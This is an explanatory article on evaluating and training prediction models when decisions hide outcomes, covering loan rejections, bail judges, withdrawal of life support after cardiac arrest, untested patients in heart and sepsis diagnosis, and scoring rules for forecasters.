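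Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of a quarter of its applicants, half of whom defaulted. One model predicts that everyone repays, and another predicts that everyone defaults. Each is wrong on half of the recorded cases, so the lender can't tell from its records which is more accurate. If all the other applicants would repay, the first model is wrong on 12.5 percent of all applicants and the second on 87.5 percent. On the half of applicants where each model makes the most errors, the first model's error rate is 25 percent and the second's is 100 percent. If all the other applicants would default, the two models' error rates swap.

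Mansouri looked for a similar reversal in 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender. Of these, 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. On the loans made, the model that gave defaults double weight in training did best of the three compared in the worst 5 percent of cases, with an average squared-error penalty of 0.661. Over all applicants, assuming a Γ of 1, its estimated penalty was the worst, at 0.813, compared with 0.805 and 0.733 for the other two.

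These estimates involve a lot of extrapolation. Nearly half of the applicants, 180,903 people, had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub lent to none of them. Mansouri therefore ran a second test using only loans with known outcomes, hiding about 55 percent of the outcomes in each of 20 trials. The odds of default among hidden and visible loans could differ by a factor of up to 3. With Γ set correctly to 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, it ranked every pair at both tail levels tested and got 16 of the 120 rankings wrong.

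In the same paper, Mansouri works out that the hidden outcomes most worth finding are those that are uncertain and strongly affect the model's penalty. Revealing about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes, starting with these, removed 61 percent of the estimated uncertainty about the tail, while revealing the same share at random removed 16 percent. But those loans had already ended, so their outcomes only had to be uncovered, whereas a lender would have to make a loan to a rejected applicant to learn the outcome.

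Certainty about a model's worst errors isn't a good goal by itself. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has a squared-error penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so its tail risk is known exactly and is lower than that of every fitted model. But its predictions don't help the lender distinguish who will repay, and its average penalty is nearly twice that of the models Mansouri trained on the revealed outcomes, which is about 0.135.

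### Training for the worst case

A lender can also use ranges of possible outcomes while it trains a model. Valdrighi and colleagues keep the ordinary penalty for accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, they assume that the bank knows a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment, and they charge the model for roughly the worst chance in that range. Let Δ be the penalty if the applicant repays minus the penalty if she defaults. The charge is

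penalty if she defaults + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

The logarithm smoothly approximates the larger of lΔ and uΔ, so the penalty has a well-defined slope everywhere. Training uses this slope to adjust the model.

In the two-group example, the bank has no idea whether the larger group would repay, so l is 0 and u is 1. The quantity to minimise becomes

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + log(1 + e^(−θ)),

which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.105. Ordinary retraining would have gone to B. The model now predicts 0.53 for the smaller group and 0.47 for the larger one, which is much closer to the full-data answer of 0.5 for both. But 0.47 is still below the bank's cutoff, so the bank goes on refusing nine-tenths of its applicants. A model can be close to the right one and still lead to the wrong decisions.

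If the bank knew only that at least one in nine people in the larger group would repay, l would be 1/9, the method would choose θ = 0, and the bank would lend to everyone.

Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the range of a rejected applicant's chance of repaying from similar applicants who received loans. Suppose the chance of repayment can change by at most 0.15 for each unit of difference between two files. A rejected applicant who differs by 0.2 units from an accepted one with a 0.5 chance of repaying must then have a chance between 0.47 and 0.53. These ranges get narrower as the bank accepts more varied applicants.

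Their guarantee covers populations that react to the model, for instance because a refusal damages someone's credit score. The target is a *stable* model, one that is already the best for the population it produces. Suppose that retraining with everyone's outcomes would multiply the model's distance from this target by a factor η below 1 each round, and that the worst-case method lands at most κ away from where full retraining would have landed. These errors accumulate to no more than

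κ + ηκ + η²κ + … = κ/(1 − η).

If η is 0.5, for example, the model ends up within 2κ of the target. The theorem doesn't show that the model settles, so it may keep moving within that distance. The bound on κ is smaller when the bank rejects fewer people and when its ranges are narrower.

In a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method's limits for rejected applicants averaged 0.16 and 0.24 by the end. The model's average loss was close to that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes, and its parameters were 0.212 away from the target, the smallest distance of any method with missing outcomes. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds did almost no better than using only the latest round, because the older data also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants. A standard correction that weights accepted applicants by their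 chance of acceptance became unstable, perhaps because people below a fixed threshold have no chance of acceptance.

One rival method, a refined form of reject inference, repeatedly fills in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions. In the two versions of the simulation where applicants reacted more strongly, it matched the average loss of the fully informed model, although it remained further from the target. This shows that filling in outcomes can work, but the simulation made this easier. A simulated applicant's chance of repaying depended only on what was in her file, so a loan officer could not have had any other information that helped predict repayment.

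The worst-case method has its own weakness, because it depends on the value chosen for L. The main experiment used the correct value. Setting L 50 percent too high raised the distance from the target to 0.282. Setting it 50 percent too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but limits that are too narrow can exclude the truth, which voids the guarantee. The bank can't determine L from accepted applicants alone, because the chance of repayment might drop sharply just below its threshold, where it has made no loans. It needs expert knowledge or some loans to randomly chosen applicants. With 2,000 of those loans, the estimate of L was 0.287, when the true value was 0.15. Using that estimate raised the distance to 0.363 but increased the average loss by only 0.001.

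### Learning from the most lenient judge

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. A bank with a single fixed threshold has no comparable records. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the lenient judges' records in a method they call *contraction*.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one each handle 1,000 cases, which the court assigns at random. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 150 of them miss trial. The strict judge releases 800, and 110 miss trial. To compare the algorithm with the strict judge, an analyst does the following:

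1. She takes the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released.
2. She has the algorithm rank them by their predicted risk of missing trial.
3. She removes the 100 riskiest, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 800, the same number as the strict judge released.
4. She counts how many of the remaining 800 missed trial.

If 60 of the 100 people she removed had missed trial, 90 of the original 150 failures remain. That is 9 percent of all cases, compared with 11 percent for the strict judge. She doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the algorithm jails only people whom the lenient judge released. The strict judge also had some skill, since removing 100 of the 900 at random would have left about 133 failures.

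The comparison depends on cases being assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge usually sat on weekday mornings and got the easier cases, the algorithm would benefit from a safer group of defendants. In practice, assignment only needs to be close to random among judges who work in the same courthouse at the same time. A defendant's behaviour after release must also not depend on which judge released him. This assumption might fail if one judge sets stricter release conditions than another.

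The comparison also needs enough cases. With 1,000 per judge, a gap of 2 percentage points is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the result in this example could easily be due to chance. An analyst can get more cases by pooling those of several lenient judges.

Contraction tests a combination in which the lenient judge makes the first 100 detentions and the algorithm adds 100 more, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would do by itself. The judge may have used information from the courtroom to choose the first 100, and the test credits any benefit from that information to the algorithm. The method also can't show whether the judge was wrong to jail any of those 100 people, or test a policy of jailing fewer people than the most lenient judge does.

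### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to bail in New York City. Between 2008 and 2013, the city's judges decided in 758,027 cases whether to release a defendant before trial. They released about 74 percent, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so it was fair to evaluate their decisions by that outcome. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk from information such as the charge, prior record and age, and tested the algorithm on cases it hadn't been trained on.

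They sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing each judge with colleagues who worked in the same place at the same time. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more of its defendants than the most lenient group and had 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates. By choosing additional defendants to jail from those the most lenient group released, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction while jailing only 2.8 points more. Jailing the full 6.6 points more would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1 percent.

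The stricter judges had therefore jailed many people who were not especially risky. Judges also released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed a court date.

The study's best-known numbers come from a simulation of the whole city in which the algorithm replaces the judges. The algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more missed dates. These figures are less reliable than the comparison between groups of judges because the simulated algorithm releases some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the behavior of released defendants with similar files. If judges had good reasons for jailing them that weren't in the files, the simulation is too optimistic.

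Later studies found further signs of error among judges. Ashesh Rambachan analysed the same number of New York decisions and found that at least 32 percent of judges made decisions "inconsistent with expected utility maximization", as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of another US city, where judges saw an algorithm's risk score and release recommendation between 2016 and 2020 and could overrule it. Only a small fraction of the judges outperformed the algorithm.

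Giving judges an algorithm's advice does not necessarily improve their decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed to test whether it does. They show that a court can compare two ways of deciding even though it never learns how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and judges see the algorithm's advice for only one of them. Without advice, judges release 800 people, of whom 690 come back to court and 110 don't. With advice, they release 780, of whom 680 come back and 100 don't, so there are 10 fewer wrong releases. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would come back if released. Judges released 10 fewer of these people in the group with advice,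 so they must have wrongly jailed about 10 more. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the advice made no overall difference. The court can make this comparison without knowing how many people it wrongly jailed in either group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their methods to a randomised trial in which some judges' case files included an algorithm's recommendation. They found that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate.

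## Withheld treatment and tests that are never ordered

A medical decision can hide an outcome in two ways. If a doctor doesn't order a test, the patient may have a disease that isn't recorded in her file. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to do badly, his file records a death. This is an *overwritten outcome* because the decision changed it, so it doesn't show how he would have done with continued treatment.

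Before an analyst can use any method for missing outcomes, she has to find the deaths that followed withdrawal and treat them as blanks.

### Deaths after a poor prognosis

A patient whose heart is restarted after a cardiac arrest may stay in a coma because his brain went without oxygen. Over the next few days, doctors test his reflexes, scan his brain and record its electrical activity, then estimate his chance of waking. If the chance seems very low, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support.

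Suppose 100 patients show a bad sign, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors can't tell which 10, and they withdraw life support from 90 of the 100, so on average 9 of the 10 recoveries never happen. The hospital's records then show one recovery among 100 patients with the sign. Doctors who read those records will trust the sign more than they should, and may withdraw life support from all of the next 100.

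Withdrawing life support also makes it harder to tell whether a treatment works, because no one sees how the patient would have done with continued care. Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues (2026), in *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, discuss a reanalysis of a trial of two heart-rhythm drugs for cardiac arrest. Among patients who reached hospital, nearly 94 percent of those whose life support was withdrawn died, compared with 28 percent of the others. Doctors withdrew it from about 14 percent of patients on each drug and 11 percent on placebo. The usual analysis found that neither drug significantly improved survival. The reanalysis tried several assumptions about how the patients would have done with continued treatment and consistently estimated larger benefits, especially for the drug amiodarone. But Santos-Miranda and colleagues stress that no statistical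 model can establish what would have happened to these patients.

### What experts think would have happened

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to fill in the missing outcomes. The study covered 2,391 patients who arrived comatose at one US medical centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or continued unresponsiveness at discharge. The other 1,431 died in ways that left their chances of recovery unclear. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the study included them in this group because doctors may have held back some treatments, such as dialysis.

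The recovery rate was somewhere between 26 percent, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86 percent, if all of them could have, a range too wide to be useful.

The timing of withdrawals gives some reason for concern. Half came within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. But half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake, and a quarter took more than 91. Doctors therefore made some decisions at a stage when many patients who went on to recover were still unconscious.

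Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists from several countries to review the 1,431 cases. Groups of three or four met by video to go through a patient's history, scans and brain recordings, and could ask for more details from the file. Each specialist then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from "no chance" to more than 50 percent.

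| Chance of recovery | All experts put it lower | Experts disagreed | All experts put it at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 518 patients (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5 percent | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10 percent | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The study's headline figure is the 913 patients, or 64 percent, for whom at least one expert saw a 1 percent or greater chance of recovery. If each of them had exactly a 1 percent chance, only about nine would have recovered. The figure also depends on the size of the panel, since asking more experts about each patient makes it likelier that at least one will put the chance at 1 percent or more.

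As a check, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The experts recognised them easily and gave none of them a chance of recovery below the 25 to 50 percent range. But this doesn't show whether experts can tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one, which is the distinction that matters for most of the 1,431.

The experts also knew that those patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. More fundamentally, as Elmer and colleagues acknowledge, the experts had learned to make these judgments without finding out how patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have done if it had continued. If years without seeing those outcomes have made the whole profession too pessimistic, a panel drawn from it will probably be too pessimistic as well.

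### Training a model on the experts' estimates

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (August 2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues used these estimates to train and test prediction models. Their version of the dataset has 2,497 patients. The outcome is known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered, and unknown for the other 1,429. They turned each expert's range into a single number, usually its upper end, and averaged the three to five numbers for each patient. Using the upper end tends to make the averages too optimistic, because an answer of "more than 1 and up to 5 percent" counts as 5 percent.

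They used *AUC* to measure how well each model ranked patients with known outcomes. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who recovered had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three of their neural networks compare as follows:

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Squared-error penalty, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, unknown outcomes |
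|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

(The second and third models also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly.)

The first model differs from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points for patients with unknown outcomes, although a hospital that compared only AUCs would think the three models interchangeable. Its training data may explain the difference. In Elmer and colleagues' data, 63 of the 300 patients with known outcomes in the most severe category of coma recovered, or 21 percent, so a model trained on them will give similar patients a similar chance of recovery. But another 951 patients in that category had unknown outcomes, and the typical expert estimate of the chance of recovery for all patients with unknown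 outcomes was no more than 1 percent.

The models may be too optimistic or the experts too pessimistic, and these data can't show which. Doctors may have kept treating some patients because a brain scan or recording looked encouraging. The models didn't have those results, only basic facts such as age, heart rhythm and early response to pain. In that case, the patients with known outcomes had better chances than their recorded features suggest, as did the defendants who brought relatives to court.

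The third model agrees closely with the experts, but it was trained to do so, and its predicted chances of recovery are far too low for patients who are known to have recovered. Predicting a 68 percent chance of recovery, the group's overall rate, for every patient with a known outcome would produce a penalty of about 0.22, much lower than the model's 0.407. Shen and colleagues argue that developers should report both kinds of performance and choose openly between them. They don't recommend a single best model, and they warn that agreeing with the experts is not the same as being right about what would have happened.

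### Hospitals that rarely withdraw life support

Where doctors rarely withdraw life support, researchers can observe outcomes they would otherwise have to guess. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* describes Korean patients who all received intensive care throughout their stay, so those who died did so despite continued treatment. This practice seems to reflect custom more than law. According to *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome*, Korea has permitted withdrawal of life support since 2018, but one Seoul hospital withdraws it only for organ donation and did not withdraw it from any patient in its 2024–2025 cohort.

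These cohorts show what happened to Korean patients in Korean hospitals, so someone still has to work out which of these patients resemble those who died elsewhere after treatment was withdrawn. Doctors who expect a poor outcome may also treat a patient less intensively without formally withdrawing treatment.

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest. They then looked for similar patients in a Korean registry and an Italian study where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support, matching them on factors such as age, the length of the arrest, and the number of signs of a poor outcome listed in European guidelines. A good outcome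 meant independence in daily life six months later, a stricter standard than Elmer and colleagues used.

| | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome in matched Korean patients | Good outcome in matched Italian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more bad signs | 0 of 133 and 0 of 69 | 0 of 133 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number of bad signs | 1 of 298 and 0 of 166 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 43 of 166 (26%) |

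After adjusting for some patients being easier to match than others, the researchers estimated that 17 to 18 percent of the 497 would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued. In the abstract, they apply this figure only to patients with an unclear prognosis, meaning fewer than two bad signs, but in the table they calculate it over all the withdrawals. If nobody with two bad signs could recover, all of the 85 to 88 expected recoveries would be among the other 194 patients, a recovery rate of about 45 percent rather than 17 to 18 percent.

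This may be too high. The patients from the trials were still unconscious when doctors withdrew life support, typically about six days after the arrest. The matching variables don't include whether the Korean or Italian patient was still unconscious at that point, so a patient who woke on the fourth day could be matched with someone still in a coma on the sixth. Doctors may also have seen discouraging evidence that the guidelines don't count.

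Another comparison in the same paper also gives no support to the estimate of 88 lost recoveries. Losing that many would lower the overall recovery rate among the trials' 2,768 eligible patients by about 3 percentage points. But when Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients regardless of whether anyone had withdrawn life support, 31 to 32 percent had good outcomes in both sets of hospitals. Differences in care could hide a gap of 3 points, so this comparison doesn't rule out the estimate.

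### Patients' wishes and reliable signs

Many doctors would reply that they withdraw life support because the patient would have wanted it or because the signs are reliable, and that few of these deaths are mistakes.

Elmer and colleagues note that a family may reasonably choose to withdraw treatment even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted severe disability. Whatever the reason for withdrawal, the death isn't evidence that the prognosis was correct, because nobody observed the outcome under continued treatment. Families often base their decision on what doctors tell them about the chance of recovery, so an overly pessimistic forecast can influence what they ask for. Elmer and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment ended solely because of instructions they had given in advance, so wishes of that kind can't explain the study's results. None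 of these studies shows how many families would have decided differently if they had heard a higher estimate.

The evidence for reliable signs is stronger. In Lagebrant and colleagues' study, 303 of the 497 patients (61 percent) had at least two bad signs. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with at least two, including those who weren't matched, had a good outcome, which is consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 0.7 percent. Because these patients kept receiving treatment, this result doesn't rely on the circular practice of counting deaths after withdrawal as proof that a sign works. But continuing treatment can also leave patients alive with severe disability, which the researchers estimated would have happened to about 23 percent of the 303.

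The reply is much weaker for the other 39 percent. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors in its cohort mostly followed guidelines when the prognosis was poor, but limited treatment early in about a third of patients with an unclear prognosis. European guidelines recommend observing and reassessing these patients. The evidence therefore suggests that most withdrawals with two or more bad signs prevent few or no good recoveries, and that some of the others probably do prevent good recoveries, though how many is very uncertain.

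### A model that ranks patients better while they do worse

Deploying a prediction model can cause the same problem on a larger scale. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts worse outcomes for them, although they benefit most from the treatment.

A hypothetical example shows how the model can appear to improve. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Before the model is introduced, all of them get radiotherapy.

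| | Predicted survival | Survivors before the model | Survivors after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.6 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (no longer treated) |

The AUC is calculated by pairing every survivor with every patient who died. Before the model, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. In 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them, the survivor had the slow-growing tumour and so the higher prediction. In another 4,800, both patients had the same prediction, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400)/10,000 = 0.60.

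After the model is introduced, 80 patients survive and 120 die, making 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The survivor had the higher prediction in 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs, and 4,000 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is now (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or about 0.71, so the model ranks patients better than before even though 20 more have died. Its average squared error has also improved, from 0.24 to 0.22, because the deaths of patients with fast-growing tumours are now easier to predict.

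A useful model can show the opposite pattern. Suppose that without preventive drugs, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. The model's AUC would then be about 0.62. If doctors give drugs to the high-risk group and its heart attacks fall to 20, the two groups have the same rate and the AUC drops to 0.50. The model now seems no better than guessing, although using it prevented 20 heart attacks.

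Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when each pattern occurs in a simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Introducing the model then changes treatment for only one of the two groups, so a change in AUC shows whether that group is doing better or worse.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
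|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best prognosis | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best prognosis | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The researchers used mathematics and simulation, with no patient data. In the simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one beforehand. The researchers recommend using the table only to look for harm after a model has gone into use without a proper trial.

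They also prove that if a model is calibrated, meaning its predicted rates match the actual rates, both before and after deployment, it can't have helped or harmed either group. If the model changes a group's treatment and this affects survival, a prediction that matched the group's old survival rate can't match the new one. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts a survival rate of 0.4 for patients with fast-growing tumours, but the actual rate is only 0.2, and that gap is a useful warning that the model has affected survival.

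Retraining a model on records shaped by its own predictions can hide the harm those predictions cause. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A model trained on past records gives certain transplant patients a 9 percent chance of survival, but the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so these patients don't get it and die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it predicts a 0 percent chance. From then on, the prediction matches the outcomes and the policy no longer changes, so the model can remain calibrated even if ECMO improves enough to save these patients.

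### Verification bias

When doctors don't order a test, the diagnosis is missing, which distorts estimates of how accurate other tests are. Suppose doctors give 1,000 patients a cheap screening test. They then order an expensive definitive test for everyone who screens positive but for only a random tenth of those who screen negative.

| | Disease, screened positive | Disease, screened negative | No disease, screened positive | No disease, screened negative |
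|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| Patients with a definitive test | 80 | 2 | 90 | 81 |

The screening test detects 80 of the 100 people with the disease. Among patients who had a definitive test, shown in the second row, it seems to detect 80 of 82, or 98 percent, because most of the people it missed never had their disease confirmed. It correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, or 90 percent, but in the second row it seems to clear only 81 of 171, or 47 percent. Confirming disease only in selected patients can bias estimates of a test's accuracy, a problem called *verification bias*. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) cite a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on this point in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*.

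Here an analyst can correct the bias by counting ten times each patient who screened negative and had that result checked, which restores the 20 missed cases and the 810 patients without the disease. This works because doctors chose those patients at random. If they had instead chosen the ones with worrying symptoms and found the disease in 10 of the 83, the same correction would turn these 10 into 100 missed cases, and the screening test would seem to detect only 80 of 180 cases, or 44 percent. An analyst who doesn't know what the doctors saw can't tell which correction to use.

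### Heart-attack prediction from ECGs

Schubert and colleagues showed in November 2026 that a model trained on tested patients can rank untested patients in the wrong order, which is worse than losing accuracy.

They studied *acute coronary syndrome*, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. It includes heart attacks, which often show on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It also includes unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a thin tube called a catheter to the heart's arteries, but they do this only for selected patients.

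In an exaggerated example of how the order can reverse, 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. In each group, 100 have a form of disease that doesn't show on an ECG but causes severe chest pain. Another 200 in the abnormal group have a visible form. Doctors test 90 percent of the patients with the hidden form because of their pain. Among everyone else, they test 80 percent of those with abnormal ECGs and 5 percent of those with normal ones.

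| ECG | Disease among all patients | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 67% (90 of 135) | 1% (10 of 865) |
| Abnormal | 30% | 31% (250 of 810) | 26% (50 of 190) |

A model trained on the tested patients associates a normal ECG with higher risk than an abnormal one. This is correct for those patients, because doctors rarely test someone with a normal ECG unless something else is wrong. Among untested patients, a normal ECG indicates much lower risk.

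In general, selecting patients for testing multiplies the odds of hidden disease among those tested by a/b, where a is the chance that doctors test someone with the hidden disease and b is the chance that they test someone without it. For patients with normal ECGs, the odds start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 0.9/0.05 = 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is the 67 percent in the table. For patients with abnormal ECGs, the multiplier is only 0.9/0.8, so the odds hardly change.

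To look for this reversal in real data, Schubert and colleagues trained three models on 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterization. The models predicted whether the patient would then get a stent or bypass surgery, with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which doctors ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test. Those patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the outcome was whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, all below 0.5, which means that patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events.

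The researchers also trained models on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone the catheter test, and applied them to the same untested visits. Models trained to predict three categories of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The AUC was 0.517 for a model trained to predict all acute coronary syndrome and 0.310 for one trained to predict unstable angina. Of the tenth of patients the unstable-angina model scored lowest, 34.3 percent had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7 percent of the tenth it scored highest.

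Some of this reversal may have a simpler explanation. In the Chinese training data, nearly a quarter of the ECGs labeled "not unstable angina" came from patients having a heart attack. A model trained to tell unstable angina from these would learn to give signs of a heart attack a low score, even if doctors had used only the ECG to decide whom to test. The three models trained on catheterized patients don't have this problem, but they were trained to predict a treatment decision. If doctors avoid operating on very frail patients, a model might learn to give frailty a low score, although frail patients are more likely to die within 30 days. Cardiac events are also an imperfect substitute for a missed diagnosis, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge.

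Whichever explanation is correct, the results show that these models were unsafe for ranking untested patients. In the researchers' simulations, adjusting for the ECG's effect on testing did not prevent the reversal. Using each patient's true chance of being tested did prevent it, but that chance depended partly on information the model couldn't see, and a hospital would rarely know it. Training the model to predict only disease visible on an ECG also prevented the reversal in the simulations, but such a model can't be expected to find patients with the hidden form.

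### Recording untested patients as healthy

Some researchers record untested patients as not having the disease instead of leaving them out. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study what happens when doctors also test some groups less than others. They call this combination *disparate censorship*. One of their examples is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Common definitions of sepsis rely on a blood test, so a patient who never had the test counts as not having sepsis.

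Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with sepsis. Doctors test 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, without regard to who is ill. The records will contain 80 cases from the first group and 40 from the second. A model trained on these records will assign the second group half the risk of the first. If doctors use the model to decide whom to test, they will test the second group even less, and its recorded rate will fall further.

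Like a death after withdrawal, "no sepsis" in an untested patient's record looks like an observed outcome. Unlike withdrawal, skipping the test doesn't change the patient's condition, and an analyst who knows who was tested can recode "no sepsis" as missing for everyone who wasn't. She could then train a model only on tested patients, but this discards a lot of data, and the model may not work well for patients unlike them.

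Chang and Wiens's method keeps everyone. It starts with a model of disease trained on tested patients and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of having the test. The first model fills in a probability of disease for each untested patient. The program then retrains it to fit these probabilities and also the original records, on the assumption that

chance of a recorded diagnosis = chance of disease × chance of being tested.

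It repeats these steps until the predictions settle. In the example, a 10 percent chance of sepsis in both groups would produce recorded rates of 8 and 4 percent, matching the records. The model can therefore fit the records without predicting a lower risk for the second group.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients and on 5,301 real hospital patients. About 90 percent of the real patients had received the blood test, so the researchers could hide some of the results and check the predictions against them. The method reduced the difference in accuracy between groups and ranked patients about as well as the alternatives.

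The method assumes that the model's inputs contain everything relevant that doctors used to decide whom to test. Chest pain breaks this assumption in the ECG example, because it affects who gets tested and is a sign of the disease, but isn't among the model's inputs. The method also can't learn from the records about a kind of patient whom doctors never test, because these patients have no recorded diagnoses of the disease whether they are healthy or ill.

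## Trying some rejected options at random

If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, no calculation can recover what the tests would have found. The most direct remedy is to test a few of these patients anyway. A bank can likewise lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, and a company can occasionally launch a product with a poor forecast. A model can then learn from the outcomes. With the right payment rule, these trials also remove a forecaster's reason to influence the decision.

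### Dividing the score by the chance of a trial

Suppose a forecaster reports each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and a bank lends to everyone above 0.6 and gives everyone else a 1 percent chance of a loan by lottery. If the bank pays her an ordinary squared-error score, she can still escape most of her penalties by reporting chances of 0.6 or less. Chen and colleagues remove this advantage by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken, so a loan made through the lottery counts 100 times as much as one that was certain.

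Let d be the probability of a loan after her report, and let s be her ordinary score if the bank makes the loan. She receives s/d with probability d and nothing otherwise, so she expects

d × E[s]/d + (1 − d) × 0 = E[s].

Dividing by the probability cancels it, so she expects the same payoff as if the bank lent to everyone, and an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. If she believes an applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying and reports that, she expects −0.21. If she falsely reports 0.5, she has a 1 percent chance of scoring −25, so she expects −0.25. Without the division, the false report would have raised her expected score almost to zero.

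Adding 1 to every score doesn't change her incentives under this scheme, because it raises her expected payoff by exactly 1 whatever she reports. She also has a reason to report her exact belief about applicants below the threshold. Reporting 0.2 when she believes 0.5 lowers her expected payoff by 0.09, whereas it made no difference when the bank paid a fixed sum for refusals.

The same cancellation works when a company chooses among several projects. If project a goes ahead with probability d_a, the expert expects

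Σ d_a × E[s_a]/d_a = Σ E[s_a],

which is the sum of her expected scores on all the projects, as if the company carried out every one. Take Othman and Sandholm's two projects, with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25. Under squared error an honest expert expects about −0.44 in total, whichever project the company favours. Reporting 0.2 for the first project lowers that by 0.09, even if the lie changes the company's choice. The expert who talked down the better developer would have nothing to gain either.

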